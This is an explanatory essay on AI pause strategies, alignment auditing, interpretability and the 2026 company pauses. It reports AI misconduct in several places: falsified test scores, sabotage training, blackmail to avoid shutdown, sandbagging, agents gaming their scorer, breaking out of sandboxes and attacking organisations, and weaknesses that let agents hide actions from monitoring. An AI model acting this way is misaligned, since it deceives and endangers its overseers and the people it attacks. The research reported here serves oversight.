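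Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, which leaves 30 months to learn. If research is only a fraction a as productive as the fitted value, the minimum time needed becomes 17.2/a months. That exceeds 30 when a is below about 0.57, and then no rule lets a company keep both promises, whatever order it pauses, slows and does research in. This limit is optimistic, because it leaves no computing power for building the final model.

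Gan then looks for a policy that would work and proposes "learn-then-replay". For the first 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and doesn't improve its models. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after a year it has four times as much. It can then repeat its original development schedule, exactly a year late, with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%, and it spends the rest on safety.

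This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At that productivity, the learning year adds 1.96 to S and the replay adds 2.78, for a total of 4.74. The company needs more than 4.05 because step hazard doubles the danger once development resumes. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value, nobody knows whether some other policy would succeed.

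With research productivity at 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. Gan compares this with 75% at full speed, but that figure assumes the higher, fitted productivity. If the dangers stay the same, his equations give a full-speed risk of about 88% at 0.69. A fair comparison uses the same productivity for both strategies. Learn-then-replay then lowers the risk from about 88% to 8% at 0.69, and from 75% to 2% at the fitted productivity.

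Customers would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise receive over five years, and they would get nothing for the first 30 months. The five-year loss is this small only because computing power grows so fast that most of the value comes later. A company with no customers for two and a half years would probably struggle to pay for the growth that the model assumes. If the government could rule out productivity below the fitted value, a milder version would be enough. The company would learn for 7.5 months and then give customers 38.9% of its computing power. Customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value, though still about half of the value in the first two years, and the risk would be 8%.

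These results also depend on knowledge from early models remaining useful for protecting people from later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as models grew more capable, learn-then-replay would need 1.07 times the fitted productivity, so it would fail even if the original guess was right. Soares's "sharp left turn" would make even more of the knowledge useless, so a year spent studying the initial model would help very little.

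The limits of 0.57 and 0.69 didn't change when Gan reran the model with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5% instead of 75%. However, he lowered the ceiling in proportion each time, down to 0.0018 a month for the 5% case.

### When a year's pause helps most

Pausing for a month is worthwhile if mA exceeds w, where m is the safety knowledge gained that month, A is the total hazard still ahead and w is the hazard of holding the current model for a month. At the start of the worked example, with the usual amount of safety research, mA is about 0.119 and w is 0.002. Near the end, the current model is already dangerous and less hazard lies ahead, so pausing does harm after month 15.9. Pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7 if the capability researchers' computing power goes to safety, but only until month 14.8 if everything goes to customers.

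The best time to start a full 12-month pause devoted to safety is immediately. This cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, provided the company then follows its original schedule a year late. Waiting could be better if stronger models make safety research more productive or if knowledge gained early fades. Gan finds that tripling productivity by the end doesn't change the best start time, and that losing half of early knowledge alone moves it only to month 2.1. With both effects, the best start is month 9.2, which leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for pausing immediately.

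A strict ceiling changes the choice because a later pause can't undo a violation that has already happened. At a ceiling of 0.0492 a month, no 12-month pause of this kind is enough, because the company returns to its usual amount of safety research afterwards. If the ceiling were about three times as high, with triple productivity and half of early knowledge lost, the pause would have to begin between months 13.5 and 15.8.

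These risk figures use what Gan calls normalised hazards. Whenever he changes how productive research is, he rescales the dangers so that full speed still gives a 75% risk. He calculated the limits for learn-then-replay with fixed hazards, which keep the dangers the same and let the full-speed risk change. The best time to pause is the same either way, but other results differ. If research productivity is half his fitted value, a ceiling misses the deadline in both cases, but it raises the risk from 75% to 82% with normalised hazards and lowers it from 94% to 88% with fixed ones.

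With normalised hazards, the rules leave these risks of catastrophe after a delay of about a year, except for the last row, which involves no delay:

| Rule | Fitted productivity | A quarter of it | No productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 16.4% | 59.7% | 80.4% |
| Pause, with capability research's share moved to safety | 20.2% | 54.2% | 70.1% |
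| Pause, with everything sent to customers | 62.7% | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | 64.5% | 99.5% | – |
| Only older models for AI research | 68.2% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| More safety research at customers' expense | 45.9% | 67.6% | 75% |

At the fitted productivity, more safety research without delay leaves a 46% risk, a pause without dedicated safety research leaves 63%, and a pause with it leaves 20%. This is a strong argument against treating alignment research and pauses as rivals, but it depends on the assumption that research is productive. Minimum shares do slightly better than a pause with research, even though customers keep about two thirds of the computing power, because safety research gets 25% of it throughout.

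The ceiling does surprisingly badly, given that the AI Futures Project considers it the best option. In the simulation, a company meets the ceiling by slowing down once its models are already dangerous, so it has dangerous models for more months. Real assessors could also demand better monitoring or make the company withdraw a model. The result is therefore evidence only against ceilings that companies meet by slowing down alone.

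Even when research achieves nothing, both pauses reduce the risk slightly. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later spends less time at each dangerous level of capability. This result depends on step hazard being exactly proportional to speed. If very rapid advances are disproportionately dangerous, catching up after a pause could increase the risk. The AI Futures Project has this worry about international agreements, because computing power kept out of capability research could produce a very fast takeoff when the agreement ended.

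### What the equations leave out

Gan assumes that companies obey the rules and that governments can both measure hazard, which no one can do at present, and tell safety research from capability research. He models the rival only as a fixed limit of 12 months, but China might speed up if it saw a chance to overtake, or slow down too if it shared the concern. A lead of six months would rule out the year of learning.

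The main calculations include danger only until AI outperforms the top experts. The reasoning is that such an AI, if people still controlled it, could help align its successors. Readers who doubt this will think the model leaves out the most dangerous part.

Most of the numbers are judgements. The length of development, the risks and the lead come from the project's example, while Gan chose the division of computing power and the square root himself. Lengthening development to 36 months lowers the two limits to 0.50 and 0.59 but raises the five-year cost to customers from 13% to 43%. The paper is a preprint, released before peer review. Gan used AI software to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulations, and says he checked all the output.

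The formula for the minimum learning time is more reliable than the figures he puts into it, which readers can replace with their own. A pessimist who thinks research is a tenth as productive as the fitted value implies would get 172 months instead of 17.2. A one-year pause would then be far too short, and the pessimist should want either a much longer pause or a way to make research more productive.

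### Taking the computing power from customers

A company could also do more safety research without slowing down if it used computing power that would otherwise serve its customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, also a preprint, Gan (2026) uses the same model to examine when this is better than taking computing power from capability research.

The company can do the same safety research with computing power taken from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves the development schedule unchanged. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each advance, so the same increase in the safety share removes 25% more hazard. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the computing power that the company will free once it no longer needs capability research. If customers could eventually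 use more than 63.5% of all the computing power, taking power from them now does less harm than making them wait. Otherwise, the company should take some from capability research as well.

Gan then caps customers' losses at the equivalent of about two months of their average service. Under that cap, concentrating extra safety research early in the period cuts the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting estimate. This is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule he tested that also slows capability research.

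That is encouraging for anyone who doubts that rivals will agree to a pause, because a single company could do this without using up any of its lead. But a 51% risk is still terrible, and in the same model a year's pause devoted to safety research reduces it much further. The extra research is a good first step if coordination fails, and it would also show whether such research is productive enough to make a pause worthwhile.

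### Existing people and the survival of humanity

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is much less willing to wait, mainly because he takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Nearly all of them will die within decades without superintelligence, which might cure ageing. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, an immediate launch increases life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

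That conclusion would be absurd if the goal were to maximise humanity's chance of survival. Suppose people can launch now with a 20% risk of extinction or wait 20 years and launch with a 2% risk. If nothing else threatens humanity, waiting raises its chance of survival from 80% to 98%. But with a constant death rate and an average of 40 years left, about 39% of the people alive today would die during the wait. By Bostrom's measure, people alive today would get an average of 1,120 years each from launching now and about 848 from waiting. Launching now is therefore the better choice for someone who counts only the lives of existing people, even though waiting gives humanity a better chance of survival. Bostrom recognises this difference and leaves an analysis that includes future generations to later work.

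When he allows safety to improve over time, both very fast and very slow progress favour an early launch, because fast progress soon makes AI safe enough and slow progress makes waiting nearly useless. The argument from slow progress is weaker if the goal is survival, because even slow progress is worth waiting for when launching now would probably cause extinction and other dangers are small.

Bostrom's argument about when to pause depends less on whose lives count. He expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers can study the AGI system itself rather than weaker predecessors. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. For a wide range of starting risks, the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it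 fully.

He also lets people test the system and decide when to launch based on the results. At first they don't know whether its risk is 1%, 99% or something in between, and they run a new test each time their work cuts the risk by a fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. People launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, which does better than a fixed launch date. But a deceptive system wouldn't fail in proportion to its risk, so people would first need interpretability or some other check on its motives.

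Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. People might see an early pause as pointless and then refuse a later one when they needed it. An exemption for national security might push development into military programmes with less oversight. Work might move to less scrupulous developers. Hardware and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, leading to an explosive advance when it ended. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these is, but each would reduce or reverse the gains in the table above. He adds that even a failed campaign for a pause might win more money for safety research.

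His preference for a late pause seems to conflict with Gan's preference for an early one. They disagree mostly about whether work on weaker models will protect people from stronger ones. But when Gan assumes that productivity triples and half of early knowledge fades, pausing at the ideal moment reduces the risk by only three percentage points more than pausing immediately. A sharper jump in productivity would make waiting more valuable, but people who wait may miss the moment. The AI Futures Project warns that a government might change its mind, or might not agree that AI had reached the chosen milestone until after it had passed more dangerous ones.

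## Experiments: what interpretability and alignment research have delivered

Experiments on today's models can show how often researchers find a hidden goal in a model, and how well they remove bad behaviour once they know about it. A mixed strategy depends on both, while all-or-nothing research depends on removal improving until it amounts to a full solution. The experiments can't settle the dispute over a sudden jump in capability, because it concerns AI that nobody has built yet.

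### Looking for a planted goal

If researchers search an ordinary model for hidden goals and find nothing, they can't tell whether the model is safe or they searched badly. An auditing experiment avoids this problem by having one team train a model to pursue a particular objective and conceal it. Other teams then examine the model without knowing the objective, and the organisers check their answers against it.

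Marks and colleagues ran an experiment like this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Their model's hidden objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways its developers didn't intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected it. In another 2025 experiment, some models deliberately underperformed on tests, and auditors who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify them.

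These experiments are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer can't take part again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built models for it to examine. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They instilled each behaviour by training one model on conversations that demonstrate it and another on invented documents that describe it. The resulting models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using two methods, one of which worked better. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour and training methods.

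The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another AI model judged at least one guess correct. The researchers did 16 runs for every combination of model and tool.

Some of the tools worked only with text. The auditor could write the first words of the model's answer, make the model write the user's next message, or have it continue a piece of raw text outside any conversation. Other tools gave access to the model's internal activity. Overall success rates included these:

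| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any one of the three text tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tool that tests models in staged conversations | 30.9% |
| Shifting internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

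The text tools did not help until the researchers added a second AI model that generated many varied prompts. Interpretability tools did less well. On the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they made the auditor slightly worse. Across all tools, the average success rate was only 22.2% on the hardest models, which had the stronger training and had learned their behaviour from conversations.

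The auditor also failed to use some of the tools and evidence it had. In two thirds of the runs that offered the tool for continuing raw text, the auditor never used it. When one model it audited faked solutions to impossible programming tasks, an interpretability tool picked up internal activity related to the format of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable auditors may need less help to use such tools well.

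Real audits could do better or worse than this. Haiku is a weak auditor, and a developer would use several tools together. But the auditor got a generous ten guesses and knew there was something to find. Behaviour that researchers plant with narrow training may also be easier to spot than a goal that emerges gradually. Since all 56 models had a planted behaviour, the success rates don't show how often an audit would report a problem in a model that has none.

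### Reading words the model doesn't write

In July, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a new way to read a model's internal activity. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer its state is a long list of numbers, h. The method, called the Jacobian lens, measures how a tiny change in that state would change the final state, which determines the model's next word. The researchers average this effect over a thousand prompts and over all later positions in the text:

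J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer).

They multiply a state by J and convert the result into a score for each word in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that this state generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later, even if it writes none of them this time.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes an experiment in which researchers asked a Claude model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the readout before the model answered "8". When they replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered "6", so the pattern was helping to produce the answer. Without any of these patterns, the model still wrote fluently, but its ability to reason in several steps fell almost to zero. That is encouraging for auditors, because a plan to deceive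 people would presumably take several steps too.

The lens also picked up behaviour that matters for safety. The readout included "manipulation" while Claude Opus 4.6 was falsifying a file of test scores it was supposed to improve honestly. In a model trained to sabotage code, words such as "secretly" and "fraud" appeared even on ordinary requests where its output looked normal.

The most worrying result came from a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The unmodified model never did so, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout before it wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to recognising a test, it sometimes threatened blackmail. So some of its good behaviour may have depended on recognising that the situation wasn't real, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on behavioural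 tests.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, is more cautious about this result in his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic. He writes that suppressing the pattern for a word may just stop the model from writing that word, and that whether a model writes that it is in a test affects what it does next. He thinks there is probably a real effect as well, because the model had refused to blackmail anyone even when it didn't mention a test.

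Nanda and two junior colleagues repeated the core experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and got broadly similar results, although the poetry and arithmetic tests failed. Nanda thinks the lens will be useful for suggesting explanations of strange behaviour but less useful for confirming them. He expects it to miss important things and raise many false alarms.

He still wants tools like this because he doesn't expect developers will always be able to rely on the reasoning models write out before answering. More capable models can do more of that reasoning internally. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

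### Hopes and doubts about interpretability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reliably diagnose lying, power-seeking and other problems in even very advanced models. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Much work remained, since researchers had found about 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and he thought even a small one might contain a billion or more.

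Amodei also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his own dates, the scan might come years after the systems it was most needed for. So even Amodei, one of interpretability's most enthusiastic supporters, wanted to gain time as well as speed up the research. He wanted export controls on chips to give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, so that they could use some of it for interpretability.

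*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) argues that anything people want to do with interpretability is probably better done without it, especially countering deception. AuditBench partly supports this, since its best tools used only text. But Gurnee and colleagues found signs that a model had recognised a test before it began writing. An auditor who saw only good behaviour would have had no reason to doubt the model.

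Nanda has moved away from the ambitious version of interpretability he once hoped for. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) doubts that current research, in interpretability or anything else, will produce highly reliable ways to check a superintelligence. Interpretability tools make errors, researchers have no ground truth to compare the results with, and finding no deception doesn't prove that there is none. But a sufficiently intelligent system could also get around tests that look only at behaviour, so he would use both interpretability and behavioural tests as layers in a larger set of defences.

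His team at Google DeepMind has accordingly stopped trying to understand models completely and now favours work that it can test on today's models, as he explained that December in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. One reason was that a simple method had proved more effective than complex ones in Anthropic's work on whether Claude recognises when it is being tested.

I think Nanda's view fits the evidence best. None of these tools would justify trusting a superintelligence, but a tool that catches some deceptive models can still be useful alongside other safeguards.

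### Automated alignment researchers

After finding a problem, developers still have to fix it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do this without much human help. They chose ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, power-seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

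For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, and shared the results before trying again. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions. A separate program scored each method by the share of the remaining gap that it closed on each benchmark:

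closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A method's total score was the geometric mean of its scores on three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed half the gap on three benchmarks and none on a fourth scored zero. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

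The agents made progress on all ten failures. For every failure, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and almost all the gains also appeared in Petri's staged conversations. But when the agents worked with only one benchmark, their improvements didn't generalise.

In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full set of agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap, which mitigates the problem but is far from solving it. A better benchmark score also doesn't measure safety productivity, because nobody knows how much the improvement lowers the later hazard.

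Chen and colleagues then gave 28 people with experience in AI safety up to eight hours each to come up with ideas. The participants averaged two and a half years in the field, and all had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

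Although the agents scored higher, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison with people. The agents could see their results and try again, while the people submitted an idea and could not revise it. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability, but a second attempt might have fixed this. The human participants also may not have been the strongest alignment researchers.

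In a fairer test of human guidance, 30 new runs started from a human idea, while in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. But all the agents had first read human research, so the result shows only that they didn't need an additional suggestion from an expert.

The difference in cost may matter more than who won. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding the computers that trained the models. Eight hours of one human researcher's time cost $1,200. If work on known failures becomes this cheap, the field gives up less alignment research when it assigns people to audits or to planning for a pause. People would then be most useful for discovering which failures to work on.

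### When the model is stronger than the researcher

In these experiments, a strong model improved much weaker ones. All-or-nothing research requires the reverse, because whoever aligns the first superintelligence will be less capable than it is. Chen and colleagues took a first step by having Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable. Sonnet scored 156 and Opus 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

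Sonnet could only create training data, not invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best brought the early version of Opus to 65% on Petri's tests for the ten failures. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet's best solution used about 2,400 examples, while some published training programmes use hundreds of thousands.

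This is good evidence that a slightly weaker AI can help train its successor on problems that both it and people can recognise. It provides little evidence about what happens when the gap in ability is large. The early version of Opus had already received some training relevant to alignment, and Sonnet was improving the same kind of score that the researchers reported. Anthropic's full training had to deal with far more than these ten failures.

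Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) by agents in the main experiments. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight attempts they tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of the cheating produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as the best. They caution that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

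They also doubt that such quick progress will extend to harder problems. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each test was short. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, so each experiment would take much longer. Alignment could keep improving but fall behind capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Other failures may have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet, and the central problem Soares describes is of this kind.

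So alignment research is advancing quickly on failures that people can measure, but there is little evidence about failures they can't measure. Staking everything on alignment research would require a reason to believe that this progress will lead to a full solution before AI becomes too capable to correct, and none of these experiments provides one.

### Bumpers

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes combining auditing and training without waiting for a full solution to alignment. Developers train a model with existing methods and audit it in several ways during training. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. They release the model once the audits stop finding such signs, and continue to monitor it. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment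 looks so hard.

Anthropic had already done something like this on a small scale. When tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed reward hacking on programming tasks, the company adjusted the training, which partly fixed the problem.

The proposal works only if the audits detect misalignment. Let a be the chance that one attempt at training produces an aligned model, and m the chance that a misaligned model passes every audit. If aligned models always pass and the attempts are independent, the chance that the first model to pass is misaligned is

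(1 − a)m / [(1 − a)m + a].

For different values of a and m, this gives:

| Chance that an attempt produces an aligned model | Audits miss 78% | Audits miss 22% | Audits miss 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 44% | 18% | 1% |
| 10% | 88% | 66% | 8% |

An audit with the average success rate on AuditBench's hardest models would miss 78% of the time. Six such audits would all miss 22% of the time if they failed independently, and more often if they shared weaknesses. Those rates may be too pessimistic here, since the auditor had to identify the behaviour, while a bumper only has to give a warning. But the bottom row shows that even excellent audits leave a considerable risk when training usually fails, because each failed attempt is another chance for a misaligned model to get through.

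Repeated use can also make the audits less reliable. Each time developers change the training until a warning goes away, they may select for a model that avoids the warning rather than one that is aligned. Anthropic thinks that developers with a full set of excellent audits might repeat this process thousands of times without much harm, but that a handful of repetitions could be too many with only two or three audits.

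Anthropic defends the audits partly by claiming that, when the essay appeared, it had seen essentially no naturally misaligned model that thorough testing clearly couldn't have caught. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Anthropic wouldn't know about a model that had successfully hidden its misalignment. The essay argues more convincingly that an AI of roughly human ability would have to hide its intentions from several quite different tests at once, including tests of its internal activity. The company expects about half a dozen good audits to be enough for such a system, though it admits that this isn't guaranteed.

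Anthropic doesn't expect bumpers to hold against systems that are far better than people at reasoning about AI safety. It hopes that by the time such systems exist, people will have trustworthy automated researchers to help find something better. Bumpers therefore depend on an intermediate stage long enough to use those researchers. They also depend on developers having time to go back and retrain a suspicious model. If each attempt takes months and a rival is close behind, a company may have to choose between retraining and keeping its lead.

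## Observation: what happened when developers tried to pause

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed work on their most capable models, knowing that rivals might gain on them. So leading developers will sometimes hold back. But the pauses were short and each company acted alone, so they are limited evidence about the long, coordinated pause that a mixed strategy might need.

### Two proposals from 2023

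In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading developer paused.

The signatories wanted everyone to stop at once, whatever any particular model could do. That September, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed tying pauses to test results instead. Their scheme has five steps:

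1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or designing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, does the same with similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
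5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The scheme could take four forms. Developers might pause voluntarily, under public pressure. They might sign an agreement to pause under certain conditions, or all use the same auditor and agree to pause if any one of their models fails. Or the law might require both the tests and the pauses.

Alaga and Schuett don't settle how dangerous a model must be to fail an evaluation, which they consider one of the hardest parts of the scheme, or how similar another model must be before its developer has to pause too. They also worry about antitrust law, since competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Passing warnings through an auditor or regulator might reduce this problem.

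### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own suspension in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also halted most work on its strongest models that month, and on 30 November Anthropic announced a further delay.

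| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Did others join? | Use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July | Reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | No, though Anthropic suspended some training that summer | Stricter controls and new safety rules |
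| Anthropic, summer | Claude models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests | Higher-risk training environments and external cybersecurity tests | Several weeks | No | Alignment and security improvements |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training got around limits on internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | No; Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September | Blocking internet access and looking for ways out of the test environment |
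| GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | One public release, planned for October | Open-ended | No | Unclear |
| Anthropic, November | No incident; the company set itself a higher standard | The main training run for its next model | At least six weeks | No | Protecting the model from theft and improving alignment |

The 11-day figure comes from Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but this is probably a mistake for 20 September, which fits both the 11-day figure and other reports.

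None of these pauses was coordinated. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in the summer, but each was dealing with its own incidents, and neither made its pause depend on the other's. As in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the companies tested their models, stopped when something went wrong and investigated. Unlike in the scheme, other developers didn't stop with them, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

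According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments during its September halt, and fixed the flaws they found before resuming training on 1 October. The agents also found a serious bug in Brotli, a data compression tool used by much of the web. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

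Anthropic's November delay is harder to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a critic of the company, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The critic still believes the delay happened, because Anthropic had disclosed it to investors in an October filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other transfers under way. Smaller research projects continued and will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

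### Promises to slow down

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself, used to commit it to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026 and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. It still delayed a model that November. A company may pause without having promised to, but it can also withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes too burdensome.

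*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies, asks for government help, saying that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, so even people with considerable influence over the pace of development felt this pressure. Another signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

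Two months later came an essay by Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower progress in capabilities. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, he argued, and a more capable swarm with the same faults as the one that attacked Hugging Face could do enormous damage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

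- Each leading company gives independent evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while keeping advanced chips from China.

Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment. The leaders of the other big laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, by Berkowitz's count. However, Altman's only specific commitment for OpenAI, as quoted in Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), was to admit independent evaluators, the part of Amodei's plan that didn't require anyone to slow down. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither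 he nor Altman endorsed the whole plan.

Governments responded in much the same way. On 29 September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on superintelligence. These arrangements don't commit anyone to pause, but they could help with a later pause, because countries need a way to exchange information before they can agree to one. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, identified competition, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition as obstacles to going further.

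By early December the companies were asking for more, but the law hadn't changed. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. It also announced a trial in which it will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on making its successors more capable. Amodei now wants Congress to impose such limits on every frontier developer. He suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford to comply with such rules more easily than small ones.

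OpenAI wants developers to prove their safeguards before AI passes each new level of intelligence relative to people. It suggests perplexity as the measure, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But UA.News reports that Pachocki admits laboratories calculate it differently, so their figures are hard to compare, which is a serious weakness in a limit that several competitors are supposed to observe. The antitrust problem is also unresolved, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

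### Would a long pause backfire?

Opponents of the 2023 letter argued that a pause would make catastrophe more likely. They reasoned that researchers improve alignment by trying a method, seeing how it fails and correcting it, so they wouldn't learn much about powerful AI if they could study nothing stronger than GPT-4. Opponents pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose model to experiment on, and said much of the theory from that period had little to do with the systems developers later built.

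They also expected a pause to leave out some countries, which would continue developing AI with fewer precautions and attract researchers who didn't want to stop. As those countries caught up, the others would come under pressure to resume. Meanwhile, chips would improve. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause. Using the added computing power all at once could produce the sudden jump in capability that makes alignment hardest. If governments built an authority strong enough to prevent every violation, it might become a permanent tyranny.

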